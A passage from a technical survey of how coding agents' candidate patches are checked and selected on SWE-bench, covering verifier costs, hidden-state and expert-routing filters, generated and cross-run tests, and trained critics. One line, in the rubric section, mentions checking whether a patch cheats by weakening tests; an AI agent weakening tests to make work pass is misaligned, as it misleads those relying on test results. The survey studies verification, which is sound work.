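If the same share of tasks reaches the third stage, r is about 1.95 with four candidates and 1.03 with 64. Generated tests are therefore a poor use of compute for small pools, at least when an agent writes a new set for every issue.

Comparing methods at the same number of candidate patches (N) leaves out the compute used to check them. DeepSWE-Preview's model card, *DeepSWE Preview*, gives a pass@1 of 42.2%, and Han and colleagues measured a best@16 of 59.26% with the four-stage workflow. Generating 16 patches takes about 16 times the compute of generating one, but with checking included, this 17-point gain took about 35 times the tokens of a single rollout.

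### The same check at three prices

The verifier uses 51,700 tokens to read a whole rollout, and the generator's count for producing one is 53,000. Because these figures are so close, the generator's count probably includes each token of the rollout only once, even though the agent processes most of those tokens again at every later turn. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching lowers the price of this repetition but not the number of tokens processed.

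Rereading the history is a large part of the cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the token use of eight models on SWE-bench Verified. In their breakdown for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached history accounted for the most tokens and the most dollars in every phase of the work.

A hypothetical rollout shows how much this affects r. The agent takes 40 turns, each adding 1,250 tokens to the conversation, for a final length of 50,000. A verifier then reads the whole conversation once. The third row uses Weinberger and Hozez's cache prices and leaves out the charge for generated tokens.

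| What is counted | One rollout | One reading by the verifier | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token once | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1.00 |
| Every token the model processes, repeats included | 1,025,000 | 50,000 | 0.05 |
| Tokens weighted by their price, with caching | 160,000 | 50,000 | 0.31 |

The third row fits a customer who pays a provider, though the true ratio is even lower than that row shows, because generated tokens cost more than input tokens and a rollout contains many more generated tokens than a verdict does. The first row is closer for someone who runs an open model on their own machines and keeps earlier work in memory, because repeated text then takes little compute.

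DeepSWE-Preview's verifier is also less than half the size of its generator, at 14 billion parameters. If computation per token is proportional to size, reading a rollout takes about 0.43 times as much computation as producing it, rather than 0.97 times. These corrections lower the estimate less for the test-writing agent, because it also works in turns and rereads its own history.

Checking therefore costs more than generating by Han and colleagues' way of counting. In money, having a model read each rollout once probably costs at most a third as much as generating it. That still matters, because at a third, reading 16 candidates would cost about as much as generating five more.

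Any value of r is also an average over runs with very different costs. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on every task, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

Saving tokens doesn't always save money. Weinberger and Hozez tested a tool that shortened the output of an agent's commands by 38.4%, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Agents sometimes responded to the shortened text with extra searches and tests, and each extra turn sent the whole conversation again. Cutting verifier calls is safer in this respect, because the rollouts have already ended and can't get longer.

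### Filtering with the generator's own hidden states

The four-stage workflow uses most of its tokens on the first reading, whose immediate purpose is to discard half the candidates. LatentSift, the method Han and colleagues' paper is named after, does this without a second model. A language model computes hidden states for every token it processes. These are long lists of numbers from which it predicts the next token. The generator has already computed them by the time a rollout ends, so filtering with them takes no extra tokens.

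LatentSift compares these states with those from earlier runs whose outcomes are known. It keeps two banks of runs from the generator's training, 1,383 that solved their task and 1,383 that failed. None come from repositories in the evaluation.

Each step of a rollout contains up to three kinds of text: the model's reasoning, the output it received from tools, and the commands and edits it issued. LatentSift averages the final-layer hidden states over each kind, which gives one vector per kind per step. For each vector, it finds the nearest vector of the same kind in each bank and computes a margin:

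margin = distance to the nearest failed run − distance to the nearest successful run

A positive margin means the step looks more like part of a successful run. LatentSift then averages the margins over the rollout, giving later steps more weight because by then the agent has seen the results of its earlier actions. The weights are 0 for the first step, 1 for the second, and so on. A three-step rollout with margins of 1, −1 and 2 would score (0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2) / 3 = 1.

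Every candidate now has three scores, one for each kind of text. LatentSift ranks the task's candidates on each score, scales the ranks from 0 to 1, and keeps each candidate's lowest rank. A candidate with ranks of 0.67, 1.00 and 0.33 gets 0.33, so only candidates that rank high on all three scores end up near the top.

A small linear model, trained on the same runs, also scores each candidate from its reasoning and commands. LatentSift converts this score to a rank and averages it with the distance-based rank. The best eight of the 16 candidates go on to the tests. The original verifier model then reads only the patches that survive, about four per task instead of 16.

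Han and colleagues compared the two workflows on the same 16 candidates per task, for four models. The original workflow used each model's own verifier, or a retrained one for CWM, which has no public verifier.

| Generator | Checking tokens per task, original | With LatentSift | Best@16, original | With LatentSift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 1,035,000 | 392,000 | 59.26% | 60.06% |
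| R2EGym-32B | 600,000 | 305,000 | 46.56% | 47.73% |
| R2EGym-14B | 575,000 | 291,000 | 43.28% | 42.95% |
| CWM | 930,000 | 467,000 | 54.21% | 54.21% |

Checking tokens fell by between 49% and 62%. For DeepSWE-Preview, r fell from 1.22 to 0.46, which saved about as many tokens as 12 rollouts use. Best@16 changed little, and the 0.8-point gain on DeepSWE-Preview is only four tasks out of 500. The result is better read as equal accuracy with fewer checking tokens.

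Han and colleagues also tried a different verifier, DeepSWE-Preview's, on R2EGym-32B's candidate pool. With that verifier, the original workflow scored 49.70%, two points above LatentSift, but used about twice as many tokens for checking.

LatentSift's advantage over the original workflow appears mostly when the two use the same number of tokens, rather than the same number of candidates. With eight DeepSWE-Preview candidates, LatentSift scores 56.92% and the original workflow scores 57.10%. But the original workflow uses roughly 1.05 million tokens to generate and check those eight candidates. LatentSift can generate and choose among 12 with about the same total, which raises its score to 58.64%.

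Much of the saving comes from moving the expensive reading to the end, after the tests have removed most of the candidates. Any filter that uses no tokens would allow this, including a random one. The hidden states are worth using only if they keep more of the correct patches, which Han and colleagues tested directly. They took the tasks where at least one of DeepSWE-Preview's 16 candidates was correct and counted how often a correct one was still there after the filter had removed half:

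| Filter | Tasks that keep a correct candidate | Best@16 after the later stages |
|---|---|---|
| LatentSift | 97.72% | 60.06% |
| Verifier model reads every rollout | 97.44% | 59.26% |
| Keep the rollouts with the fewest steps | 95.29% | 58.39% |
| Keep the rollouts with the fewest tokens | 94.87% | 57.24% |
| Keep a random half | 93.19% | – |

Random filtering does well because most solvable tasks have several correct candidates. If four of the 16 are correct, a random half includes at least one of them 96% of the time. LatentSift still does better: it discards every correct candidate on 2.3% of solvable tasks, compared with 6.8% for random filtering.

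On R2EGym-32B, keeping the rollouts with the fewest steps worked about as well as using hidden states with LatentSift. The simpler rule preserved a correct candidate on 92.40% of solvable tasks, compared with 92.13% for LatentSift, and its best@16 was 47.60%, compared with 47.73%. A developer could apply it to any agent without training a scorer or storing a bank of old runs.

The bank of failures was more useful than the bank of successes. For DeepSWE-Preview, measuring distance only to failed runs gave a best@16 of 59.86%, while measuring distance only to successful runs gave 58.05%. This may be because failed runs resemble one another more than successful ones do, but the experiment doesn't test this.

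LatentSift still needs some computation to search the banks, and someone has to collect labeled runs first. It also needs the generator's hidden states, so it can be used only with open models or by companies that run their own models. Customers who use a closed model through a provider receive only text.

### Expert routing, text overlap and length

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Generation therefore has another by-product, a record of which experts handled which tokens. This record gives a rough picture of how the model processed the text. Two papers with the same first author use it to look for agreement among candidates, as in a majority vote, except that two patches can agree without having the same text.

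In *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) read the routing at the point in each step where the model stops reasoning and starts to act. For each rollout, they collect the set of experts active at those points. They compare every pair of rollouts by dividing the number of experts they share by the number that appear in either. The system submits the rollout that is most similar to its four nearest neighbors.

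With 16 rollouts per task on SWE-bench Verified, this method raised the score from a random pick's 49.2% to 51.4% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 55.4% to 57.8% for gpt-oss-120B, and from 41.3% to 44.2% for gpt-oss-20B. Recording the routing added about 7% overhead to generation. For the two larger models, at least one rollout was correct on 69.8% and 75.8% of tasks, respectively, but the method closed only 11% to 12% of the gap between a random pick and that ceiling.

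Like a majority vote, Chen, Yu and colleagues' selector fails when correct answers are rare. In pools where they controlled the mix of right and wrong answers, it did worse than a random pick when fewer than about 40% were right.

Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, apply a similar idea to the finished patch. Their method, Risa, feeds the issue and each patch through the model once and records the routing. It uses only the quarter of the patch's tokens that were least predictable to the model, since much of a patch is routine syntax that any candidate would contain. Risa then submits the patch whose routing agrees most with that of the others. Reading the issue and a patch once takes far less compute than reading a whole rollout.

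They tested this on pools of four patches from two gpt-oss models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and compared it with rules that use no information from inside the model:

| Rule for choosing one of four patches | Average score | Headroom recovered | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 44.9% | 0% | None |
| Patch length | 46.7% | 11% | The patches |
| Overlap in changed lines | 48.0% | 19% | The patches |
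| Agreement in expert routing | 48.2% | 21% | The router's record |
| Perfect selector | 60.9% | 100% | The hidden tests |

Routing beat a random pick by 3.3 points but beat overlap in changed lines by only 0.2, well within the margin of error. The overlap rule needs only the patches, so it works with any model, including closed ones. It credits patches that share some of their lines, so it can help where the exact-match vote described earlier could not. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the two rules were again nearly equal, with routing at 45.2%, overlap at 45.0% and a random pick at 41.7%.

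Risa also pairs a selector that needs almost no compute with a generator that needs a lot. Besides choosing the final patch, it uses routing to guide each rollout. At every step, the model proposes 16 actions and the system carries out one. The pools in the table came from these guided rollouts, which use about 16 times as many tokens for proposed actions as ordinary rollouts do.

On a subset of 200 tasks, Chen, Nian and colleagues compared guided and ordinary rollouts, with four of each per task. For gpt-oss-20B, the full system with guided rollouts scored 50.5%, compared with 45.4% for a random pick from ordinary ones. For gpt-oss-120B, a selector that combined text overlap with routing scored 55.3% on both pools, so the extra tokens used by guided rollouts did not raise its score. Comparing the pools only by the number of rollouts per task would miss this difference in token use.

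Choosing the final candidate by step count gives mixed results. Chen, Yu and colleagues tested selectors that used only step count, on tasks where some rollouts succeeded and others failed. The best of these was 3.9 points worse than a random pick for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and less than a point better for the two gpt-oss models. Routing gained 4.7 to 5.0 points on the same tasks. Step count can still work as a first filter, as it did for R2EGym-32B, because a filter that keeps eight of 16 candidates only has to keep at least one correct one.

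## How well do tests pick the right patch?

Running a patched program shows what the patch does, which an agent can't learn by comparing the text of patches. But the agent has to write the most important tests itself, using the same issue report it may have misread when it wrote the patch.

### From a pool of candidates to one patch

Execution-based selection usually follows five steps:

1. Run the repository's existing tests on each candidate. A test that passed before the change and fails after it suggests that the patch broke something. Some of these failures are harmless, because an old test can have the buggy behavior written into it. A selector may therefore keep the candidates with the best results instead of insisting on a perfect score.
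2. Write reproduction tests from the issue report. Each one should fail on the unpatched code, which shows that it triggers the bug, and pass once the bug is gone.
3. Run every reproduction test on every remaining candidate.
4. Rank the candidates, usually by how many tests they pass.
5. Break ties by picking at random, taking the shortest patch or asking a model.

In an invented example, a function that averages a list of numbers crashes on an empty list. According to the bug report, it should return 0 instead. Patch A makes it do that. Patch B prints a warning and returns 0 on any error, so it also hides real mistakes, such as passing in a list of words. Patch C returns an empty value instead of 0.

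| Test | Patch A (correct) | Patch B (wrong) | Patch C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing: the average of 2 and 4 is 3 | pass | pass | pass |
| New: an empty list doesn't cause a crash | pass | pass | pass |
| New: an empty list gives 0 | pass | pass | fail |
| New: a list of words still causes an error | pass | fail | pass |
| New: an empty list prints a warning | fail | pass | fail |
| Tests passed | 4 | 4 | 3 |

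Two of the five tests have no effect on the choice because every patch passes them. The last test checks for a warning that nobody asked for, and it cancels out the only test that shows Patch B is wrong. Patches A and B therefore tie, and the tie-break decides whether the system submits a correct patch.

### Tests that miss wrong patches and tests that reject correct ones

A generated test may fail to separate correct patches from wrong ones, or it may reject correct patches because they lack something the issue never required. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "weak specification" for tests that check too little and "solution bias" for tests that depend on one particular way of writing the fix.

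Benchmarks for test-writing usually check that a new test fails on the buggy code and passes on the developers' fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shows only that the test can distinguish those two versions. The test may cover only one example of the bug, or depend on the wording of a message in the developers' version.

Lu and colleagues measured both problems on 619 tasks in ten programming languages. They collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for these tasks, averaging 45 correct and 89 wrong per task. Twelve combinations of model and agent software wrote a set of tests for each task, and the researchers ran each set on all of that task's patches. A patch counted as accepted only if it passed every test in the set.

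The table shows four of the twelve. The last column gives the precision ceiling (the limit for a very large pool) for a generator with a solve rate of 0.3. The ceiling is a rough guide because the rates are averages over very different tasks.

| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right | Approximate ceiling at a solve rate of 0.3 |
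|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% | 5.49% | 56% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepts the most correct patches of the four but has the lowest ceiling, because it also accepts about twice as many wrong ones as GPT-5.6-sol. A larger pool can make up for false rejections only if some correct patches can pass. A test that requires a warning no sensible fix would print will reject every correct patch, however many the agent generates.

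One of Lu and colleagues' cases comes from Caddy, a web server. Its `default_bind` setting should accept several network addresses, but the server failed to start when it reached the second one. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix, which is the usual standard for a good test. But the test didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a wrong patch. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. Neither requirement is in the issue report. Across the whole pool of patches for this task, the test rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

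These figures understate how well generated tests would work in ordinary use. Lu and colleagues left out tasks whose bugs their panel of test-writing agents could consistently reproduce, so the remaining tasks are unusually hard. Judging more than 130 patches without an error is also much harder than picking one correct patch from ten. And a selector that counts passes can still choose a correct patch that fails one bad test, as long as the others fail more tests.

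Weak tests were a problem for repair programs before language models. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Long and Rinard of two such programs, SPR and Prophet, which searched through large sets of possible edits. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Because the programs stopped at an early patch that passed, searching through more edits reduced the number of bugs they fixed correctly.

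### What CodeMonkeys paid for selection

CodeMonkeys was one of the first repair systems designed to generate many patches and select among them. In January 2025 it scored 57.4%, about halfway between the scores it would have gotten by choosing randomly and by choosing perfectly among its ten candidates.

A small open model first reads every Python file in the repository, except those in test folders, and marks the relevant ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks these, and the system reuses the selection for all ten candidates. For each candidate, the model then writes a test, a short script that tries to reproduce the bug. It runs this on the unpatched code and revises it until the test reports the problem. Next it writes a patch, runs the test with and without the patch, and revises the patch or the test. It has up to eight turns for the test and eight for the patch. Revising the test at this stage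 matters because a test that reports an error on the buggy code might still report one after a correct fix.

At the end of this process, each issue has ten patches and ten test scripts. Ehrlich and colleagues compared four ways to choose a patch, listed here from worst to best:

1. A model reads all ten patches and picks one.
2. The system runs all ten scripts on all ten patches and picks the patch that passes the most.
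3. The scripts narrow the pool to three patches, and a model reads those and picks one.
4. The scripts narrow the pool to three patches, and a model writes new tests to tell them apart, looks at the results and then picks one.

The fourth method produced the 57.4%. All four beat a random pick. The model did worse than the scripts when choosing from the full pool, but was more useful once the scripts had removed most candidates. None of the methods used the repository's existing tests, which Ehrlich and colleagues list as a possible improvement.

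Ehrlich and colleagues also published the cost of the language models for all 500 issues:

| Stage | Total cost | Share | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant files | $354 | 15% | $0.71 |
| Writing tests | $440 | 19% | $0.88 |
| Writing and revising patches | $1,366 | 60% | $2.73 |
| Selecting a patch | $132 | 6% | $0.26 |

In CodeMonkeys, selecting a patch cost 26 cents per issue and raised the score by 11.6 points over a random pick. Generating one more candidate, with its test, would have cost about 36 cents per issue, so checking was good value by this measure.

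Selection was inexpensive partly because the tests already existed. The cost ratio r is about 0.07 if writing the tests counts as generation and about 0.42 if it counts as checking. The fair figure is somewhere in between, since the agent also used the tests to improve its patches. Both ratios leave out the machine time for about 100 script runs per issue.

### Where each kind of verifier levels off

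In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared a verifier that runs tests with one that only reads the rollout. They trained an open 32-billion-parameter model to write patches and sampled 26 rollouts for each task in SWE-bench Verified. A single rollout solved 34.4% of the tasks, and at least one of the 26 was correct for 64.4% of them.

The test-based verifier uses a second model, trained as a testing agent. This agent explores the repository, reads the existing tests, and writes a script with ten new tests covering different inputs and edge cases. The verifier first runs the repository's existing tests and gives a score of zero to any candidate that does worse on them than the best in the pool. The other candidates score one point for each new test they pass.

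The execution-free verifier is a model with 14 billion parameters. It reads the issue, the full rollout and the patch, and estimates the probability that the patch is correct.

Both verifiers did better than a single rollout, but they soon leveled off as the pool grew, at 43.7% for the tests and 42.8% for the model. Combining them raised the score to 51.0%. The four-stage workflow whose cost Han and colleagues measured is based on this hybrid, but the hybrid ranks the last candidates differently, giving each one point per new test it passes plus the probability the model assigns it.

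Since the probability is between 0 and 1, it normally affects this final ranking only when two patches pass the same number of tests. Such ties are common. For most of the problems that Jain and colleagues examined, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and wrong patches. Most of the tests either failed to reproduce the bug or failed on the developers' own fix, mainly because the tests had bugs.

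Some tests were "toxic", meaning that a wrong patch passed them and a correct one failed. These were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests on a small group of problems. Discarding the candidates that the model scored lowest reduces the harm, because fewer wrong patches remain that could pass a toxic test. Without this step, the hybrid scored 49.8%.

The next table shows what each kind of test contributed to the hybrid.

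| Selector, with 26 candidates | Score | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 43.7% | 31% |
| Model only | 42.8% | 28% |
| Model and existing tests | 47.4% | 43% |
| Model, existing tests and new tests from Agentless | 48.8% | 48% |
| Model, existing tests and new tests from the testing agent | 51.0% | 55% |
| Perfect selector | 64.4% | 100% |

More than half of the improvement over the model alone came from the existing tests, which need no tokens to write. The new tests added another 3.6 points when the trained agent wrote them, but only 1.4 when Agentless did. Agentless, a system by Xia and colleagues, writes tests without exploring the repository.

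Jain and colleagues also made one of the few direct comparisons between writing more patches and writing more tests. With 16 patch-writing runs per task, the hybrid scored 47.6%. Adding five more patch-writing runs raised the score to 48.4%, while adding five test-writing runs instead raised it to 49.3%. The researchers note that a test-writing run usually takes considerably less compute.

This suggests that once there are 16 candidate patches, checking them can replace generating more. The evidence is weak, though, because the two options differ by only four or five tasks out of 500, and the comparison used one generator and one starting point. Starting with 16 patches also gives test-writing an advantage, because each new test applies to all of them.

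### Running each rollout's tests on the others' patches

Agents often write tests while they work on a patch, so a pool of rollouts usually comes with a pool of tests. Each agent has normally revised its patch until its own tests pass, so those results are a poor basis for comparing patches. Wu and colleagues note that a new test can also rest on the same reading of the issue that produced the broken patch. If an agent misreads the issue as asking for a function to return an empty value, it will write a patch that does so and a test that confirms it.

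Tests from other rollouts are less likely to share the mistake. Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, measured how much this helps. They ran the open model Qwen3.5-27B eight times on each task in SWE-bench Verified. Each run produced a patch, a set of tests that try to expose the bug, and a set of regression tests that guard nearby behavior. The selector then runs all the test sets on all the patches. A patch's score is the average, over the test sets, of

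0.3 × share of bug-exposing tests passed + 0.7 × share of regression tests passed

The regression tests get more weight because generated bug-exposing tests are less reliable, and because Bahrami and colleagues consider silently breaking working code the more serious mistake. The exact weights hardly matter, since seven nearby settings changed at most five of 500 outcomes.

| How the patch is chosen | Tasks solved, out of 500 | Headroom recovered |
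|---|---|---|
| Average single run | 338.6 | 0% |
| Each patch scored only on its own tests (estimate) | 346 | 11% |
| First candidate in a fixed order | 362 | 34% |
| Each patch scored on all the runs' tests | 376 | 54% |
| Perfect selector | 408 | 100% |

These counts come from Bahrami and colleagues' own grading. In the official evaluation, the full system solved 374 tasks. Scoring each patch on all the tests solved 30 more tasks than scoring it only on its own tests. Using all the tests required no extra model calls, but it took 21,635 runs of a test set on a patch, or about 44 per task after removing duplicates.

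The tests contribute less than the table first suggests. The fixed-order rule doesn't compare test results across runs, yet it solved 362 tasks, 19 more than the best single run. Bahrami and colleagues describe the order as based on size, so a preference for small patches probably explains part of this gain. Cross-testing adds 14 tasks to the fixed-order rule's total. The full selector also relies on size. On 304 of the 495 tasks it covered, the tests left at least two patches with practically the same score, and it chose the shortest.

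Much of the compute used to generate candidates is also wasted. Bahrami and colleagues calculate that a perfect selector would need only about 2.2 candidates per task to match the score they got with eight. All eight runs succeeded on 234 of the tasks and all eight failed on another 92, so the choice of candidate could not change the result on those tasks.

In most of the remaining failures, the patch didn't fix the bug. Of the 126 tasks the system failed in the official evaluation, 115 had a patch that applied cleanly but didn't pass the hidden tests for the bug. Only six had a patch that broke something else. The regression tests, or the agents' own caution, seem to leave few regressions to prevent, so better selection would have to come mainly from better tests of the reported bug.

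Agents can also use the cross-test results to revise their work. In *TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), four agents each write a test and a patch, and the system runs every test on every patch. Each agent then sees how its test did on all the patches and how its patch did on all the tests. A test that fails on every patch is probably too strict, and a patch that fails most of the tests is probably wrong. An agent that sees only its own test and patch can't tell which one is at fault when the patch fails the test.

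Revision improved the tests more than the patches. Gokul and colleagues measured how often an agent's test failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix. The rate rose from 77.4% to 84.1% after one round of revision, but only to 84.4% after two more. On 433 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, three rounds raised the patches' average score from 57.8% to 59.8%. The full procedure costs 12 times as much as running a single agent. A perfect selector would have scored 68.4% using only the four original patches.

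Gokul and colleagues also found that agents wrote better tests when they had to fix the bug too. Agents that wrote only tests had a success rate of 71.3%, compared with 77.4% for agents that also wrote a patch. This is one reason to take tests from the rollouts, as CodeMonkeys and Kozuchi do, instead of asking a separate agent to write them. The drawback is that cross-testing can't correct a mistake that all the agents share.

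### Writing tests that make the candidates disagree

The tests described so far check whether a patch fixes the bug. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TestGRAD*, give the test-writing model a different goal, which is to find a test that some candidates pass and others fail. Their system starts with the repository's own tests and repeats three steps up to eight times:

1. Run the current tests on every candidate.
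2. If any test gives different results for different candidates, stop, and have a separate agent use the results to pick a patch.
3. Otherwise, record the failed attempt and have the model revise the tests.

In a revision, the model can read the repository's test code, add tests, correct outdated ones or delete those that no longer apply. It also receives a short list of lines that recur in failed attempts, so that it doesn't repeat an idea. In one task from Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, three attempts in a row checked whether warnings had disappeared, and every patch gave the same result. The next attempt checked the structure of the table of contents instead, and the patches gave different results.

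He and colleagues tested this on patches that different agents had submitted to the SWE-bench leaderboard. With four agents, the best one alone solved 79.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and a random pick among the four happened to score the same. At least one of the four was correct on 87.0%. They gave the same patches to several selectors, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7:

| Selector, with patches from four agents | Score | Headroom recovered |
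|---|---|---|
| Model judge that runs no tests | 79.0% | −3% |
| Agentless selector | 80.4% | 15% |
| Trae selector | 80.6% | 18% |
| TestGRAD, choosing the patch that passes the most tests | 80.8% | 21% |
| TestGRAD | 84.2% | 64% |

Searching for tests on which the candidate patches disagree scored 3.4 points higher than counting the tests each patch passes. According to He and colleagues, a wrong patch can pass many weak tests, while a correct one can fail an outdated test. Their method still depends on the agent that makes the final choice, because a test that splits the candidates, as the toxic tests in R2E-Gym do, doesn't show which patches are right.

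Repeated revision had the largest effect. Without it, the score fell to 75.0%, 4.2 points below a random pick, so a selector that relies on its first attempt at a test can do worse than picking at random. When the model couldn't read the repository's test code, its tests often failed to run in the project's own setup, and the score fell to 81.2%. When it could only delete outdated tests and not correct them, the score was 81.8%.

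The 64% is the best result from a range of pool sizes:

| Agents in the pool | Random pick | TestGRAD | Perfect selector | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.8% | 81.2% | 82.8% | 47% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 81.2% | 83.4% | 46% |
| 4 | 79.2% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 64% |
| 5 | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.0% | 53% |
| 6 | 78.7% | 83.4% | 88.0% | 51% |

A safer estimate is that the method recovers around half, close to the figures for CodeMonkeys, R2E-Gym's hybrid and Kozuchi. Adding the fifth and sixth agents to the pool also lowered the score, although it raised coverage. Both were weaker than the best agent in the pool, so they added more wrong patches than correct ones on the tasks where the selector had both kinds to choose from.

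TestGRAD and Kozuchi look even more alike on tasks where some candidates are correct and some are wrong. Kozuchi chose a correct patch on 142 of its 174 such tasks (82%), while a random pick would have been right 60% of the time. With four agents, TestGRAD chose a correct patch on 70 of 84 (83%), compared with 54% for a random pick. The two pools differ in too many ways to show which method is better.

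Searching for a good test also helps in competitive programming, where tests are simpler because each program reads an input and prints an output. A selector can work without the correct output by running all the candidates on an input and giving a vote to each program that prints the most common output. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that random inputs work poorly for this vote because correct and wrong programs print the same output on most of them. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 of the official test inputs worked better than 64 random ones.

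Ma and colleagues trained an agent to take two candidate programs, run them, and search for an input on which they differ. With 64 candidates and a limit of 512 inputs per problem, picking a candidate at random scored 62.8% on the Olympiad problems, selecting with random inputs scored 70.2%, and selecting with the agent's inputs scored 74.5%. On OJBench, a harder set, the corresponding scores with a larger generator were 37.1%, 44.2% and 48.6%. The agent used more compute for the same number of inputs, since it needs several model calls to find each one, while a short program can produce random inputs with almost no compute.

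## How well do models pick the right patch without running tests?

A verifier that only reads code doesn't need a working installation of the project, so it can check patches even when nobody can get the tests to run. But it has to predict what a patch will do without running it. These verifiers differ in how much they read before predicting, and in whether they score one patch at a time or compare two.

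### Critics trained on finished rollouts

A trained critic is a language model that has learned from rollouts with known outcomes to predict whether a new rollout succeeded. The SWE-Gym verifier, which Pan and colleagues released in 2025, takes a rollout and its patch as input and outputs "yes" or "no". The rollout's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

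The OpenHands critic, built for the open-source agent of the same name, raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4% by choosing among five rollouts per task (Wang, 2025, *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*). Wang found it more effective than prompting an existing model to choose. The critic is a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, further trained to predict a value for every action in a rollout. In training, the last action's target is 1 if the finished rollout passes the unit tests and 0 if it fails. Each earlier action's target is 0.99 times that of the next action, so the first action of a successful 40-step rollout has a target of about 0.68, and every action in a failed rollout has a target of 0.

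In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested four public critics on patches from generators that the critics' developers had not used. They sampled 32 rollouts per task from each of three models. Their paper lists the SWE-Gym verifier as OpenHands-32B-Verifier.

| Generator | Pass@1 | SWE-Gym verifier | R2E-Gym verifier | SWE-Lego verifier, 8B | SWE-Lego verifier, 30B | Coverage |
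|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Hero-7B | 50.0% | 52.9% | 55.9% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Hero-14B | 57.4% | 62.0% | 62.6% | 60.6% | 61.0% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Hero-32B | 60.1% | 63.8% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 64.0% | 79.8% |

The best critic for each generator recovered between 23% and 30% of the headroom, and the worst result was 11%. No critic was best for all three generators, and the larger SWE-Lego verifier was no better overall than the smaller one. The gap between the selected score and coverage kept widening as the pool grew. Jain and colleagues had also found in R2E-Gym that the execution-free verifier stopped improving at 42.8%.

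Part of the trouble may be that critics of this size judge code poorly. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers by AUC, the chance that a random correct patch scores higher than a random wrong one, so random guessing gives 50%. It follows SWE-RM, a critic that Shum and colleagues published in 2025, both in using AUC and in limiting how many wrong patches the training data contains for each correct one.

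On 500 rollouts from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Gym's verifier had an AUC of 61.0%, R2E-Gym's 64.3% and DeepSWE's 66.7%. An OpenHands critic from 2026 scored 48.6%, no better than chance. Four large general models with no special training scored between 69.4% and 75.9%.

AUC is an imperfect guide to selection, though, because it compares patches from different tasks as well as patches for the same task. A verifier can get a good AUC by giving high scores to every patch for easy issues, which doesn't help it choose among ten patches for one issue.

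### Exploring the repository before judging

A critic that reads a rollout sees only the files that the agent happened to open. If the agent missed a second place where the program calls the broken function, the critic will probably miss it too. Dockerless, the verifier that Zeng and colleagues built, looks for itself:

1. It reads the issue and a reference patch and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it could break.
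2. For each question, a separate agent searches the repository with read-only commands and returns a short answer with evidence.
3. The model reads the issue, both patches and the answers, then outputs 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. The probability of 1 is the score.

Dockerless has only 9 billion parameters. To create its training data, Zeng and colleagues had a larger model work through the same three steps on patches with known test results, then kept only the examples where its verdict matched those results. Dockerless reached an AUC of 81.0%, five points above the best general model.

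But Dockerless needs a reference patch already known to be right, which an agent working on a new bug doesn't have. Zeng and colleagues designed it for training agents on old issues, where the developers' fix is available. An agent trained on its scores solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified, almost as much as the 62.4% solved by one trained on real test results. Some of Dockerless's lead in AUC may come from the reference patch, which critics like R2E-Gym's don't use.

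*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* uses exploration in a way that also works on new bugs. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository for up to 30 turns and writes a checklist (a rubric) for the issue. The checklist covers whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether they do what the issue asks, whether the patch cheats by weakening tests, and whether the code should behave properly when it runs. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. A second model, GPT-5, then reads each patch and marks every item as met or not met. The score is

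sum of the weights of the items met / sum of all the weights

A patch that meets items with weights of 3 and 1 but fails one with a weight of 2 scores 4/6, or 0.67. The agent writes one checklist per issue, so the compute per candidate falls as the pool grows, as it does with generated tests. Marking a patch takes little compute because GPT-5 reads only the issue, the checklist and the patch.

The experiment used 16 candidates per task from each of two generators. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the tests and the reference patch for two of the rival methods, and GPT-5 did the scoring for methods that needed a judge.

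| Selector | Qwen3-32B | Headroom recovered | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 22.6% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Similarity to the other candidates | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Tests written by the agent | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Similarity to the agent's own patch | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
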